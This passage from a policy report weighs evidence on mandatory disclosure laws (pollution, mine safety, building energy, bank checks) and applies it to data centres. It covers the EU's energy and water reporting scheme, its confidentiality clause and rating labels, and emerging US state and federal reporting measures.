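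Bauckloh and colleagues found that the companies in the programme became more efficient, but their total emissions fell by less than those of unaffected companies. They criticise the studies by Tomar and by Downar and colleagues for counting only emissions from regulated sites, which would miss any emissions that companies moved elsewhere. But their own figures come from a commercial provider that estimates a company's emissions from its mix of business activities when the company does not report them. Such an estimate could easily miss a real improvement at a particular factory.

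Tomar's result also depends partly on trusting the sites, which certify their own reports. The EPA runs electronic checks and can question odd figures, but it had taken no enforcement action under the programme by the time of the study. Given what happened in Gujarat, actual emissions may have fallen by less than the reported 7.9%. Tomar also found that US companies increased their capital spending relative to Canadian ones, which is consistent with real changes to equipment, though the spending figures cover whole companies and not just the sites in the programme.

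Tomar's most useful finding for designing a law is that emissions fell after the EPA published the figures, but did not fall significantly when sites first had to measure emissions and report them privately to the agency. The evidence on timing is weaker than the main result, because Tomar had to estimate emissions for the years before measurement began. Still, it suggests that measurement alone may not be enough to change a company's behaviour.

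Managers apparently used the figures to compare their sites with their competitors'. Sites that turned out to emit a lot relative to similar ones later made larger cuts, and emissions within each industry became more alike. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from customers, investors or the general public. But the effect was larger in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests that companies were also worried about future laws.

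Yang and colleagues suggest a different cause. In their sample, emission rates fell by 10% at power plants with publicly traded owners, which they interpret as a sign of shareholder pressure. Both explanations could be right, since the two studies cover different industries. However, data centre owners are most likely to face local complaints or planning disputes, and neither study attributes its results to these.

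Some disclosure laws have had no detectable effect. Bauckloh and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Matisoff that found no improvement from emissions reporting laws in individual US states. Yang and colleagues cite research on older disclosure laws for electricity companies, which found that the cleaner companies became cleaner afterwards while the dirtier ones hardly changed. In Gujarat, by contrast, the dirtiest factories improved most. A plausible reason is that the regulator there punished the worst performers, while a disclosure law without penalties mainly rewards companies that already look good.

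### Mines and large buildings

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made listed US companies include their mines' accidents and safety citations in their financial reports. Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners were exempt. At the listed companies' mines, citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. As Downar and colleagues note, the mine safety regulator already had the information, and the new law only drew attention to it. This is a second case where moving known facts into a more prominent document seems to have changed conduct. However, listed companies differ from other mine owners, so the result depends on the assumption that both groups of mines would have followed the same trend without the law.

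Unsafe mines, like a data centre's water use, do local harm that people nearby care about. Downar and colleagues also cite a study of China, where a rule on social responsibility reports was followed by lower waste water and sulphur dioxide emissions in the cities where the affected companies were based. Greenhouse gases are a harder test of disclosure, because each site causes a tiny share of the damage, which is spread across the whole world.

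Large buildings are physically the most similar to data centres. They stay in one place, their energy use is metered, and the landlord often controls the cooling while tenants control much of the equipment. Washington, D.C. passed the first US energy benchmarking ordinance in 2008. Such laws require owners of large buildings to calculate their energy use in a standard way and disclose it.

*EnergyStar++* (2019) collects estimates of energy savings. A review of 24 city and state programmes found that all but one of the evaluations showed some reduction over two to four years, ranging from 1.6% to 14%, with most between 3% and 8%. The 14% figure matches an estimate for New York City's programme over four years. But a more detailed analysis of New York attributed savings of only 4.9% in offices and 2.5% in residential buildings to the city's mandatory energy audits. A study of Austin, New York,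 San Francisco and Seattle found an average saving of 3%.

The low end of the range is the safer estimate because energy use can also fall with mild weather, empty floors or better light bulbs. An evaluation that only follows buildings covered by a law can credit the law with those reductions too. Chicago's disclosure policy was associated with a 6.7% decrease in vacancy in downtown buildings, which is some evidence that tenants pay attention.

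Offices probably also have more waste to find than data centres. Electricity is a small part of most office tenants' costs, and it may be years since anyone checked the ventilation closely. A data centre operator pays engineers to watch its power use all day. Its water use may get less attention, since water is usually much cheaper.

### Customer checks in banking

Banks have run know-your-customer checks for decades. Anti-money-laundering rules require them to identify their customers, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. The rules are expensive, and there is little evidence that they reduce crime.

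The harshest critique of anti-money laundering rules is Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), which estimates that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover from criminals.

The first estimate depends on the world's total criminal income, which nobody knows. But even if the true total were a tenth of Pol's figure, the authorities would still be taking only about 1% of it. The comparison of costs with recoveries does not use that total, but it relies on surveys of what banks spend on checks, some of which they would carry out anyway for their own protection.

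A better objection is that recovered money is the wrong measure of success. If a fraudster gives up because no bank will open an account, there is nothing to recover. Bank records also help the police convict people of other crimes, and those convictions don't appear in Pol's ratio. But the ratio also leaves out harm to honest customers, such as people who lose their accounts because a bank finds them too risky or too much trouble to check.

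Levi, Reuter and Halliday argued in 2018 that governments had made little serious effort to find out whether the anti-money-laundering system achieves its goals, and that a proper evaluation would need better data. Nearly every country has adopted similar rules, so a difference-in-differences study would have no obvious comparison group. The costs of the checks are well documented, but their benefits are unknown. Pol's figures make it seem unlikely that the checks intercept much money, but they don't show how much crime the checks deter.

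Checks on people who rent large amounts of computing would involve far fewer customers, so they should cost much less in total. Success would be at least as hard to measure, because a cloud provider that turns away a dangerous customer may never learn that the customer was dangerous.

### What carries over to data centres

The Gujarat result on false reports should apply well to energy and water, because a second engineer can measure both again, and a few surprise visits would cost almost nothing compared with a billion-dollar campus. Security is harder because two competent auditors can honestly disagree about it. Assigning auditors independently is more valuable when ownership is concentrated. When five companies own most of the world's AI compute, an auditor who annoys one of them loses access to a large part of the market.

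The fall in pollution is less likely to be repeated at data centres without other changes. Gujarat had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that cut off factories' utilities, whereas a data centre's permit may not limit its water use.

The risk that companies will shift activity to sites that don't have to report is probably greater with data centres than it was with power plants. A power company can move only a limited amount of generation between plants, because the grid needs electricity in particular places, but much computing work can be moved hundreds of miles. If a law covers only sites above a certain size or in one state, a cloud provider could move work to sites outside it and report an improvement. To detect this, a regulator would need each company's total as well as the figures for individual sites.

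Most of the better estimates in these studies are effects of about 3–13%, and they are closer to a one-time drop than to a reduction that repeats every year. Growth can quickly outweigh a drop of that size. If a region's data centres increase their water use by 30% a year, an 8% saving is gone in less than four months. The region would still have used more water without the law, but residents worried about an aquifer care about total use. The companies that Bauckloh and colleagues studied improved their efficiency without a matching fall in total emissions, and a data centre owner that keeps expanding could do the same.

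Tomar's evidence on comparison between competitors applies mainly to smaller operators. Factory managers could look through detailed figures from thousands of other sites. A hyperscaler can already compare its own many sites, so it would learn less from a public register than an operator with two data centres would, though the threat of legislation could affect both.

The effect of a data centre law is also hard to measure because so few companies own the sites. If Microsoft changed the cooling at all its sites because of a law in one state, water use would fall in the comparison group too, and a difference-in-differences study would understate the law's effect. Audits are easier to test, because a regulator that cannot audit every site in the first year could choose the first sites by lottery and use the rest as a comparison group.

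## What compulsory energy and water reporting has produced in the European Union

The European Union made data centre reporting compulsory in every member country at once, so researchers have no comparison group like the one in Gujarat and cannot yet tell whether the scheme has changed how operators behave. But after three annual rounds, they can see how many operators report, how believable the figures are and who can see them.

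The reporting scheme comes from the recast Energy Efficiency Directive (EED) of 2023. *Towards Planet Proof Computing* (Commins and Irion, 2025) states that EU rules for the sector aim to make data centres climate-neutral, energy-efficient and sustainable by 2030.

### Who reports, and what

The duty applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power of at least 500 kilowatts (kW), which is small by AI standards. The 206-megawatt data centre that Crusoe announced in Abilene is about 400 times that size. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

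The directive required operators to publish a list of facts about each site by 15 May 2024, leaving out trade secrets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) also requires them to send figures to a European database. (A delegated regulation is a set of detailed rules that the Commission, the EU's executive, writes under powers granted in an earlier law.) The first figures were due by 15 September 2024. Since then they have been due by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year. Countries with their own reporting portal pass the data on to the database.

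The company that runs a data centre files the report, and each data centre on a campus needs its own. If the Abilene campus were in the EU, Crusoe would have to report on the buildings it operates. OpenAI would not have to report under this scheme, though the EU's AI Act requires developers to document the energy their models use.

| What the operator files for each site | What the database shows the public |
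|---|---|
| Name, owner, operator and location | Number of reporting sites in each country, by size |
| Installed computing power, total energy, energy used by computing equipment | National and EU totals for power and energy; average PUE |
| Total water and drinking water | National and EU totals for all water; average WUE |
| Waste heat reused, renewable energy by source | Average shares |
| Backup arrangements, server and storage capacity, data traffic | Nothing |

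The rules define most of these quantities carefully. Operators have to count all the water that enters the site, so drilling a well would not normally lower the reported total. They must also keep a record of their meters and measurement points for ten years. But the regulation doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the figures.

### How many took part

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), its first technical report on the scheme, counts 770 data centres that reported in the first round. Some later news articles mistakenly give 770 as the number required to report, but the figure includes at least 101 centres below the 500 kW threshold for mandatory reporting and none from Czechia, Romania or four other countries.

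In the technical report, EY and two research institutes estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres, which would mean that 35% took part. But the estimate covers centres of every size, and nobody knows how many of them exceed 500 kW.

The real compliance rate could be quite different. The consultants counted 608 reporting centres above the threshold, which would be a rate of 28% if all 2,199 centres had to report, or 55% if half of them were too small to have to. Even the total is uncertain, because the consultants took many of their estimates from a commercial directory in which listing is voluntary. No complete register of operators exists, so the Commission has the same problem when it tries to chase missing reports.

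Participation varied widely between countries:

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Germany supplied 44% of all the reports. Its Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 requires data centres of 300 kW or more to report, which brings in more small sites. Centres that opened before July 2026 must also reduce their PUE to 1.5 by July 2027 and to 1.3 by July 2030, and newer ones must reuse a rising share of their waste heat. German operators therefore had reasons beyond EU reporting to install meters, although the technical report does not test whether this is why so many of them reported.

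Germany and the Netherlands missed the original deadline, and the Commission was still receiving data from the first round in June 2025. Ireland had trouble setting up a collection system. The 18 Irish centres that reported were all above 500 kW, but they were a small part of one of Europe's larger data centre industries.

### Impossible values

Many of the figures cannot be right. For example, the reporting centres had an average of 17,075 kW of installed computing power. That equipment would use 17,075 × 8,760 hours = 150 million kilowatt-hours if it ran at full power all year, but average consumption was only 20 million. The medians, 1,287 kW and 8 million kilowatt-hours, look much more believable. A few operators may have entered watts instead of kilowatts, which could explain much of the difference.

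The consultants checked each centre's energy use against its installed power, and only 68.7% of centres passed. Some centres' figures implied that they ran at full load for more than the 8,760 hours in a year, and others' implied fewer than 50 hours. About 14% of centres had a missing or implausible PUE. The consultants rated 76.8% of centres reliable overall, so some of those centres must not have passed the energy check. Their tables also differ slightly on the number of reporting centres above 500 kW, with 608 in one and 597 in another.

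Most of these errors look like confusion. A data centre gains nothing by claiming to have run for more hours than there are in a year, whereas the auditors' false readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit. The database had no automatic checks, so an operator who typed an impossible number got no warning. The consultants asked workshop participants to rate the reporting process, and 75% of the 71 who answered called it difficult or fairly difficult.

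In the first round, centres reported impossible values more often than they left values out. About 3% of centres omitted their total energy use, and 9% omitted their water use. Operators could omit some figures that year if they gave a technical reason.

### Sites with tenants

Colocation sites, where tenants own the servers, made up 54% of the centres that reported. The landlord often cannot see what the servers are doing, and what it does know may be confidential under its contracts with tenants. To allow for this, the regulation let landlords report server and storage capacity for only part of the floor in the first two rounds, as long as they stated how much of it the figures covered. Landlords can also set up an anonymous system for collecting figures from tenants.

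Colocation is a weaker excuse for missing energy figures. The rules require computing energy to be measured at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery-backed equipment that feeds the servers. The landlord usually runs this equipment, so it can work out a site's PUE without asking the tenants for data. It cannot easily report how much useful work the servers did with the energy.

Tenants can still affect a centre's PUE. The average was 1.43 at colocation sites, 1.31 at centres that companies run for themselves and 1.24 at "co-hosting" sites, where the operator supplies the servers as well as the building. The consultants suggest that a colocation landlord has to cool the whole building to suit its most demanding customer and must often keep spare capacity ready under the lease.

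### What the usable figures show

After the consultants had removed the least believable entries, the average PUE was 1.36 and the average WUE was 0.58 litres per kilowatt-hour. These averages give more weight to sites that use more energy. The breakdown by size is more informative:

| Installed computing power | Average PUE | Average WUE |
|---|---|---|
| 100–500 kW | 1.63 | 0.19 |
| 500–1,000 kW | 1.64 | 0.56 |
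| 1–2 megawatts | 1.55 | 0.41 |
| 2–10 megawatts | 1.47 | 0.50 |
| Over 10 megawatts | 1.21 | 0.70 |

The largest centres have the lowest energy overhead but use the most water per unit of computing energy. Greater reliance on evaporative cooling would explain this pattern. If the register had collected only power usage effectiveness (PUE), which measures energy overhead, the largest centres would have looked best and their higher water use would not have shown.

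The water figures are less reliable than the energy figures. They cover only 458 centres because the consultants left out those that reported no water use, so the average is higher than it would be for the whole sector. They also exclude the water that power stations use to generate the centres' electricity.

A few sites account for much of the water. The average centre took in 21,214 cubic metres in a year, but the median was only 647, about a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool. A national average is therefore of little use to a town with one of the heavy users.

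The smallest centres perform slightly better than the next size up, although small sites are usually less efficient. The consultants suspect that the more ambitious operators volunteered to report, as the theory of unraveling predicts. But 57 of the 101 smallest centres were in Germany, where many of them were required to report.

### The second and third rounds

The clearest evidence on the second round of reporting comes from the Netherlands, which published reports for 104 data centres in 2025, 24 more than the year before. Uptime Intelligence's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) compares this with outside estimates of 184 to 289 data centres in the country. Uptime Intelligence is the research arm of the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres.

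More centres reported, but 27% of them gave no energy figures, and those centres had 48% of the floor space. On average, they were therefore about two and a half times as large as the centres that gave figures. Small landlords with poor meters would not produce that pattern, so either some large operators chose to withhold their figures or large sites have some difficulty that small ones do not. The first explanation seems more likely, since large companies can better afford meters and staff.

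In September 2026, Uptime Intelligence's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* reported that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round of reporting. It says the Netherlands has been more open with its data than any other member state, and argues that this openness exposed lasting problems with data quality and the directive. Uptime's customers include operators who must report, so it has some reason to emphasise the scheme's faults, but its Dutch figures come from published reports that others can check.

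Less is known about the third round. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, cites Euronews' *EU moves to curb data centre energy and water use* (2026) for an unnamed Commission official's remark that only half of the 770 centres required to report had done so this year. The remark is hard to interpret because 770 is the number that reported in the first round. It could mean that only about 385 centres reported in 2026, which would be a sharp fall, or that about half of some other total did, which might be an improvement.

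### The confidentiality clause

The directive requires operators to publish their energy and water performance unless the law protects it as a trade secret. It requires the European database to be made public only in aggregated form. Article 5(5) of the 2024 regulation restricts disclosure further by requiring the Commission and national governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres".

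The clause classes all of this information as commercially sensitive and refers to exceptions in two EU laws, one on access to official documents and the other on access to environmental information. If a Frankfurt resident requests one site's water use, an official can cite the clause as a reason to refuse, without having to decide whether releasing the figure would do real commercial harm.

The text matches proposals from Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, which is good evidence that the Commission took up the industry's request. However, the directive already required aggregation, and the European Commission (2023) planned to publish the database in aggregated form in a December 2023 draft of the regulation, so the idea did not come only from the industry.

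Critics argue that the clause breaches the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information held by authorities. Under the treaty, authorities may withhold information to protect legitimate commercial secrets, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. The clause declares every figure for every site confidential, so authorities cannot weigh that interest. Members of the European Parliament also protested in a letter, although Parliament could have blocked the regulation in 2024 and did not.

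Companies say the clause protects trade secrets and security. Some of the figures are commercially sensitive. If a landlord has 10 megawatts of installed computing power and its tenants use an average of 4, a customer who knew both numbers could guess that the landlord was short of business and demand a lower rent. Security is a good reason to hide a site's backup arrangements, because knowing them would help a saboteur choose a target.

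Neither reason applies well to a yearly water total, which reveals little about prices or customers and nothing about how to break into a data centre. Backup arrangements are not among the facts that operators must publish under the directive, so the Commission could have kept them secret without hiding the rest. The blanket clause is therefore broader than the industry's own arguments support. It is harder to say whether the clause also breaches the treaty, which gives the strongest protection to information about emissions. That category would include exhaust from backup generators but may not include water or electricity use.

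The clause applies to authorities, so a company can still publish its own figures, and the directive requires it to. But if the company claims the figures are a trade secret, a resident has no other way to get them. As the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* explains, the operator must still submit the information even if the public never sees it.

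The secrecy probably makes the scheme less effective. In the American programme that Tomar studied, emissions fell significantly only after reports became public. The EU has so far kept site-level reports private, so operators cannot look up a competitor's site and neighbours have no figure to take to a planning meeting. Secrecy also hides errors, since outsiders could have spotted many of the impossible values within days of publication.

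However, operators who expect publication may refuse to report, and the gaps in the Dutch data suggest that some do. Penalising operators that don't report would address this more directly than promising to keep their data secret. Some national schemes have penalties, but a government without a full list of its data centres will struggle to enforce them.

### Labels from A to G

On 21 September 2026, the European Commission adopted the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). Each data centre above 500 kW will get an electronic label with bands from A (best) to G. According to Mereu, the scheme covers energy, water, reuse of waste heat, clean energy and help in balancing the electricity grid. The first labels are due by August 2027.

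The label would be the first information about individual sites that the EU itself releases. Agence Europe reported on a draft that would let anyone look up a site's label in the European database but keep the other figures confidential. A resident could learn that a nearby data centre was in a poor band for water, but not how many litres it had used. A large site in a good band can easily use more water than a small site in a poor one.

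A council could still use the labels by refusing to discuss an expansion until the operator explained its D rating, and a cloud customer could require a B rating in its contract. These uses fit the theory that disclosure works best when the operator needs something, but they also give operators their first strong reason to make their figures look better than they are. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026), the Commission designed the label to use data that operators already report. If nobody audits that data, regulators should watch for PUE figures that cluster just inside the edge of a rating band, much as pollution readings did in Gujarat.

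Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have two months to object to the adopted text. They cannot amend it, so members who dislike one rule would have to reject the whole label. The two months, counted from 21 September, ended around 21 November 2026, although either institution could ask for two more. The regulation becomes binding only if neither objects and the EU then publishes it in its Official Journal.

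### How saving energy can lower the rating

Replacing old servers with efficient ones reduces both of the energy figures that make up PUE, and can make the ratio worse.

Suppose a data centre's computing equipment uses 100 units of energy and another 25 go to overhead such as cooling and power losses. The operator then installs servers that do the same work with 80 units. Overhead falls only to 24, because pumps, transformers and lighting use nearly as much as before.

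| | Old servers | Efficient servers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 100 | 80 |
| Overhead | 25 | 24 |
| Total | 125 | 104 |
| PUE | 125 ÷ 100 = 1.25 | 104 ÷ 80 = 1.30 |
| Band | B | C |

The site now uses 17% less energy to do the same work, but its energy band has dropped from B to C. To keep its PUE at 1.25, the operator would have had to cut overhead to 20 units. It could also regain its B rating by leaving 20 units' worth of idle servers switched on, which would waste 21 units of energy.

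WUE has the same weakness because it also divides by computing energy. If the site's water use fell from 50 units to 45 after the upgrade, its WUE would rise from 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50 to 45 ÷ 80 = 0.56.

Operators pay for electricity, so few would run idle servers just to get a better label. The greater danger is that the label rewards spending on cooling equipment but not on servers, where the savings may be larger. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the spring draft for not addressing the efficiency of computing equipment.

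A better measure would compare energy use with the work done. The database already records server capacity, but the consultants who analysed the first round warned that the capacity figure may not capture the performance of servers built around graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. It would be simpler to publish each site's total energy and water use beside its ratios. In the example, anyone could then see that the site's total had fallen from 125 units to 104.

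### Green certificates

Critics outside the industry have objected most sharply to how the label treats clean energy. A European power producer gets a certificate, called a guarantee of origin, for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it generates, and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. A data centre that buys enough certificates to match its yearly consumption can count all its energy as renewable.

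For example, a site might use 100 gigawatt-hours a year, half of it at night when gas plants supply most of the local grid. If it buys certificates for 100 gigawatt-hours of midday solar power, its renewable share is 100%, even though it still uses just as much electricity at night, mostly from gas. Mereu, drawing on reporting by EUobserver, calls this a loophole that would let centres running on fossil fuels earn a good rating.

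In the first round of reporting, data centres reported that 87% of their energy was renewable, while renewables supplied only 45% of the electricity consumed in the EU. Certificates accounted for about 70% of the renewable energy that data centres claimed. Another 29% came from long-term contracts with particular producers, which are more likely than certificates to fund new wind and solar farms, and 0.2% was generated on site. Without certificates, the renewable share would have been roughly 26% (87% × 0.3).

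The Commission at first planned tighter rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft limited when and where the certified electricity had to be generated. Companies objected that this would raise their costs. A revised draft in July let operators use certificates from other EU countries, according to CBINEWS's *欧盟放宽数据中心排放评级规则，行业游说似乎比减排更有效* (2026), which retells a Financial Times report. The critics appear to be right that annual certificates reveal little about the power a site uses. Matching consumption with clean generation hour by hour would be more informative but cost more.

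### Do Finland and Spain need different scales?

The scheme also has critics in industry. In *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, objects that a data centre in southern Spain has to meet the same criteria as one in Finland, where cold air does much of the cooling. The Commission will publish a document that puts PUE in the context of local weather, but the document will not change a site's band.

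A cooler climate makes a low PUE easier to achieve. The technical report gives typical PUEs of 1.1–1.2 in the Nordic countries and notes that operators in Greece would find such figures hard to reach. But the consultants saw no clear pattern in average PUE across member states. Because the data are patchy, the size of the climate effect is uncertain.

Whether the scale should adjust for climate depends on who is using it. Someone judging how well a manager runs a site should allow for the weather. A company deciding where to put its servers, or a government worried about total demand, needs to know how much energy each location uses, and a climate-adjusted A for a hot site would mislead them. Adding a separate ranking against other sites in the same climate could satisfy both groups.

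CCIA also objects that the water rating may push operators away from evaporative cooling and towards systems that use more electricity. The trade-off is probably real, since the first-round figures show large sites doing well on energy and badly on water. But it is also a reason to rate water, because without that rating an operator could improve its score by drawing on the local supply, leaving less for its neighbours. CCIA's third complaint is that the scheme's clean-energy measure accepts renewables and nuclear power but leaves out geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and power from batteries. This affects fewer sites, and the Commission could correct it without redesigning the label.

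### Planned minimum standards

A label lets an operator accept a G and carry on. On the day it adopted the rating scheme, the Commission also opened a consultation on minimum standards, which runs until 14 December 2026. Mereu reports that these thresholds are under discussion:

- **Energy.** Existing centres would need a PUE below 1.5 by 2030. New ones would need a design below 1.3, and actual performance below 1.4 within three years of opening.
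- **Water.** WUE could not exceed 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour by 2030.
- **Clean energy.** All of a centre's energy would have to be renewable by 2030.

The energy limit would mostly affect small and older sites. In the first round, centres of 500–1,000 kW had an average PUE of 1.64, while those above 10 MW averaged 1.21 and would pass easily. The water limit would mostly affect the largest centres, which averaged 0.70, and many of them would have to change their cooling within a few years. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a voluntary industry agreement, had set the same water target for 2040. The water standard is therefore likely to be the hardest of the three for big AI campuses to meet, especially if operators can satisfy the clean-energy rule by buying certificates.

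In a position paper written before the consultation, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called performance standards premature and potentially harmful, and asked for a phased approach based on evidence. The poor quality of the data partly supports this argument, because a regulator cannot set a sensible limit without knowing how sites perform. But operators supplied the data and are responsible for some of its largest gaps. If missing figures were enough to delay a standard, companies that opposed it would have a reason to keep reporting badly.

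Mereu expects the standards to become binding in the second quarter of 2027, which looks too early. The Commission plans only to propose a law in that quarter, according to *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) from ManagEnergy, an EU information service for energy agencies. Parliament and national governments would then have to negotiate it. A supporting study began in early 2026 and will last 24 months, so the proposal is due before the study ends. The Commission plans to review how well the labels work by the end of 2028, when operators will have had little more than a year to respond to the first ones.

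## Reporting laws, local secrecy and public permission in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's reporting scheme. Private data centres face no binding federal energy standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, and no general federal law requires operators to publish the resources each site uses. What residents can find out depends on their state, on what their council has agreed to keep confidential and on whether the builder still needs public permission.

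### New Jersey's twice-yearly reports

On 27 August 2026 Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey signed a law that makes data centres report their energy and water use every six months to the Board of Public Utilities, the state's utility regulator. The law applies to data centres of any size, except those that health-care providers run for their own use (McKillop and McGowan, 2026, *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*). Each report must include the name of the owner or operator, the site's address, its total energy use, the energy its computing equipment uses, its water sources, its backup power and its agreements with electricity and water suppliers. Operators must report peak daily water use as well as the total, so heavy use during a dry August should show up.

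The duty lasts three years, after which the board decides whether to make it permanent. An earlier bill would have required quarterly reports, but it was vetoed in October 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NJ S4293* (2025).

McKillop and McGowan write that the board must post each report on its website within 30 days. Sites that receive state financial incentives must also report efficiency measures, including PUE and WUE, which the board keeps confidential unless it can combine data from at least five sites. This secrecy achieves little, because readers can calculate both ratios from the energy and water totals the board is supposed to publish.

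Accounts differ on how much the public will see. Nieto-Munoz (2026), in *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*, reports that the state will release a summary and that the law limits what people can get through records requests. The disagreement may come from the drafting. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3379* (2026), the bill as introduced, makes information submitted under "this subsection" confidential, but that subsection covers publication, and nobody submits information under it. Established sites had to file by 27 November 2026, so the board's first publications should show which account is right.

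Knapp (2026) reports in *Sherrill acts on data centers. Critics want more* that environmental groups split over the law. Some welcomed it, but Ben Dziobek of Climate Revolution Action Network objected that operators submit their own figures, with no independent audit and no limit on what they use. The lack of an audit is probably easier to fix than the lack of a limit, because the board regulates utilities that sell power and water to these sites and could compare many of the reports with the utilities' bills.

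### California's two water laws

California also went from a veto to a law within a year. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 93, which would have required data centres to report their expected and actual water use. According to GovTech, he was reluctant to add reporting duties before understanding their effect on businesses and consumers. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Diane Papan, later introduced two more bills, and Newsom signed both on 21 September 2026.

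The first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026), requires an owner or operator to give its water supplier an estimate of its water use before applying for a business licence, and to repeat the estimate on the application to the city or county. The estimate covers the maximum day, the maximum month and the average year. When renewing the licence, the company must report its actual use in the previous calendar year, by source, and state what type of cooling it has. It provides all of this information under penalty of perjury, which gives whoever signs the form a personal reason to check it.

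The law doesn't require anyone to publish the figures or collect them in one place. A resident can ask the city for them under the state's public records law, and may then have to argue over whether they are a trade secret. A researcher who wanted a statewide total would have to ask every city and county.

The final text of Papan's bill also omits indirect water use, which is mainly the water that power stations consume to generate a site's electricity. The bill covered it in May, according to the California Department of Water Resources' *Legislative Snapshot* (2026). Indirect use is much larger than direct use. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* puts direct consumption by US data centres at 17–19 billion gallons a year and cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons for their electricity in 2023. But the power station may be in another river basin, so a town planning its own supply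 mostly needs the direct figure.

The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026), forbids a city or county to permit a new data centre, or an expansion that raises peak water use, until the applicant has supplied a water supply assessment, projected water use and details of the expected workforce. From 2028 the applicant must also supply a plan for cutting water use in droughts of increasing severity. The applicant must pay the full cost of any pipes, treatment or storage the project needs. Meeting these conditions does not by itself entitle the applicant to a permit, so the city or county may still refuse.

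AB 2469 therefore follows the theory of disclosure more closely than New Jersey's law does, because officials get the figures while the company still needs their consent. It does not cover a finished site that never expands, though AB 2619 would still cover that site when its licence comes up for renewal.

Other states have withdrawn tax incentives. Maine ended an equipment tax exemption for data centres that begin operating on or after 1 August 2026, according to ION Analytics' *DWM Data Center Legislative Tracker* (2026), and New Jersey abolished a $500 million tax credit programme on the day it adopted its reporting law.

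### What Washington collects and might collect

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, has long collected data on electricity sales from utilities. It does not have a comprehensive count of how much electricity data centres use, so national figures come from models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimates on equipment shipments and assumptions about how hard each device runs. It estimates that data centres could use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

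The Energy Information Administration (EIA) has arguably had the power to require energy data from data centres since 1974. A letter on the website of Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a law from that year that lets the agency require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". The letter says Congress and the public lack the data to check a pledge by seven technology companies to provide or pay for the electricity generation they need. The EIA chose to start with voluntary pilots. In March 2026 it approached 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, and asked each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). Its administrator told Warren that the pilots were a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey.

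On 27 November the agency proposed that survey. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, and the EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. The notice does not state whether answering would be compulsory. It puts the total cost to respondents at $1,158,268, or about $830 per report. Official estimates of paperwork costs tend to be too low, and most European operators who were asked called their reports difficult, but even ten times that sum would be trivial compared with the cost of a data centre. That weakens Newsom's original reason for caution, at least for energy.

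The EIA would publish only aggregate figures. Grid planners would benefit, and a neighbour would learn nothing about the site next door.

Utilities may soon also report data centres' electricity use. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual questionnaire for utilities. If so, the agency could check operators' reported use against utilities' sales to them.

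The most ambitious proposal is the Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced on 29 October 2026. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the EIA would have to publish information about existing and proposed sites. Operators would have to disclose who owns a site, how much energy and water it uses, and what costs might fall on other utility customers. They would also have to say whether the owners have signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials, whether union workers helped build the site, and whether it is within 1,000 feet of a school, hospital, home or national park.

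A company that failed to report, or whose report was incomplete or misleading, could be fined up to $1 million a day. The five largest cloud operators together spend about $2 billion a day on property and equipment, so the fine for a short delay would matter little to them, but failing to report for a year could cost a company $365 million. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Vindman would have to introduce it again.

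| Measure | Who receives the figures | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's reporting law | State utilities board | Reports for each site, though accounts differ on how much; efficiency ratios only in aggregate |
| California AB 2619 | Water supplier; city or county | Nothing automatically |
| California AB 2469 | City or county, before it decides on a permit | Whatever enters the permit file |
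| EIA survey (proposed) | EIA | National statistics |
| Data Center Oversight Act (bill) | EIA | Ownership, energy, water and secrecy agreements |

### How a builder stays anonymous

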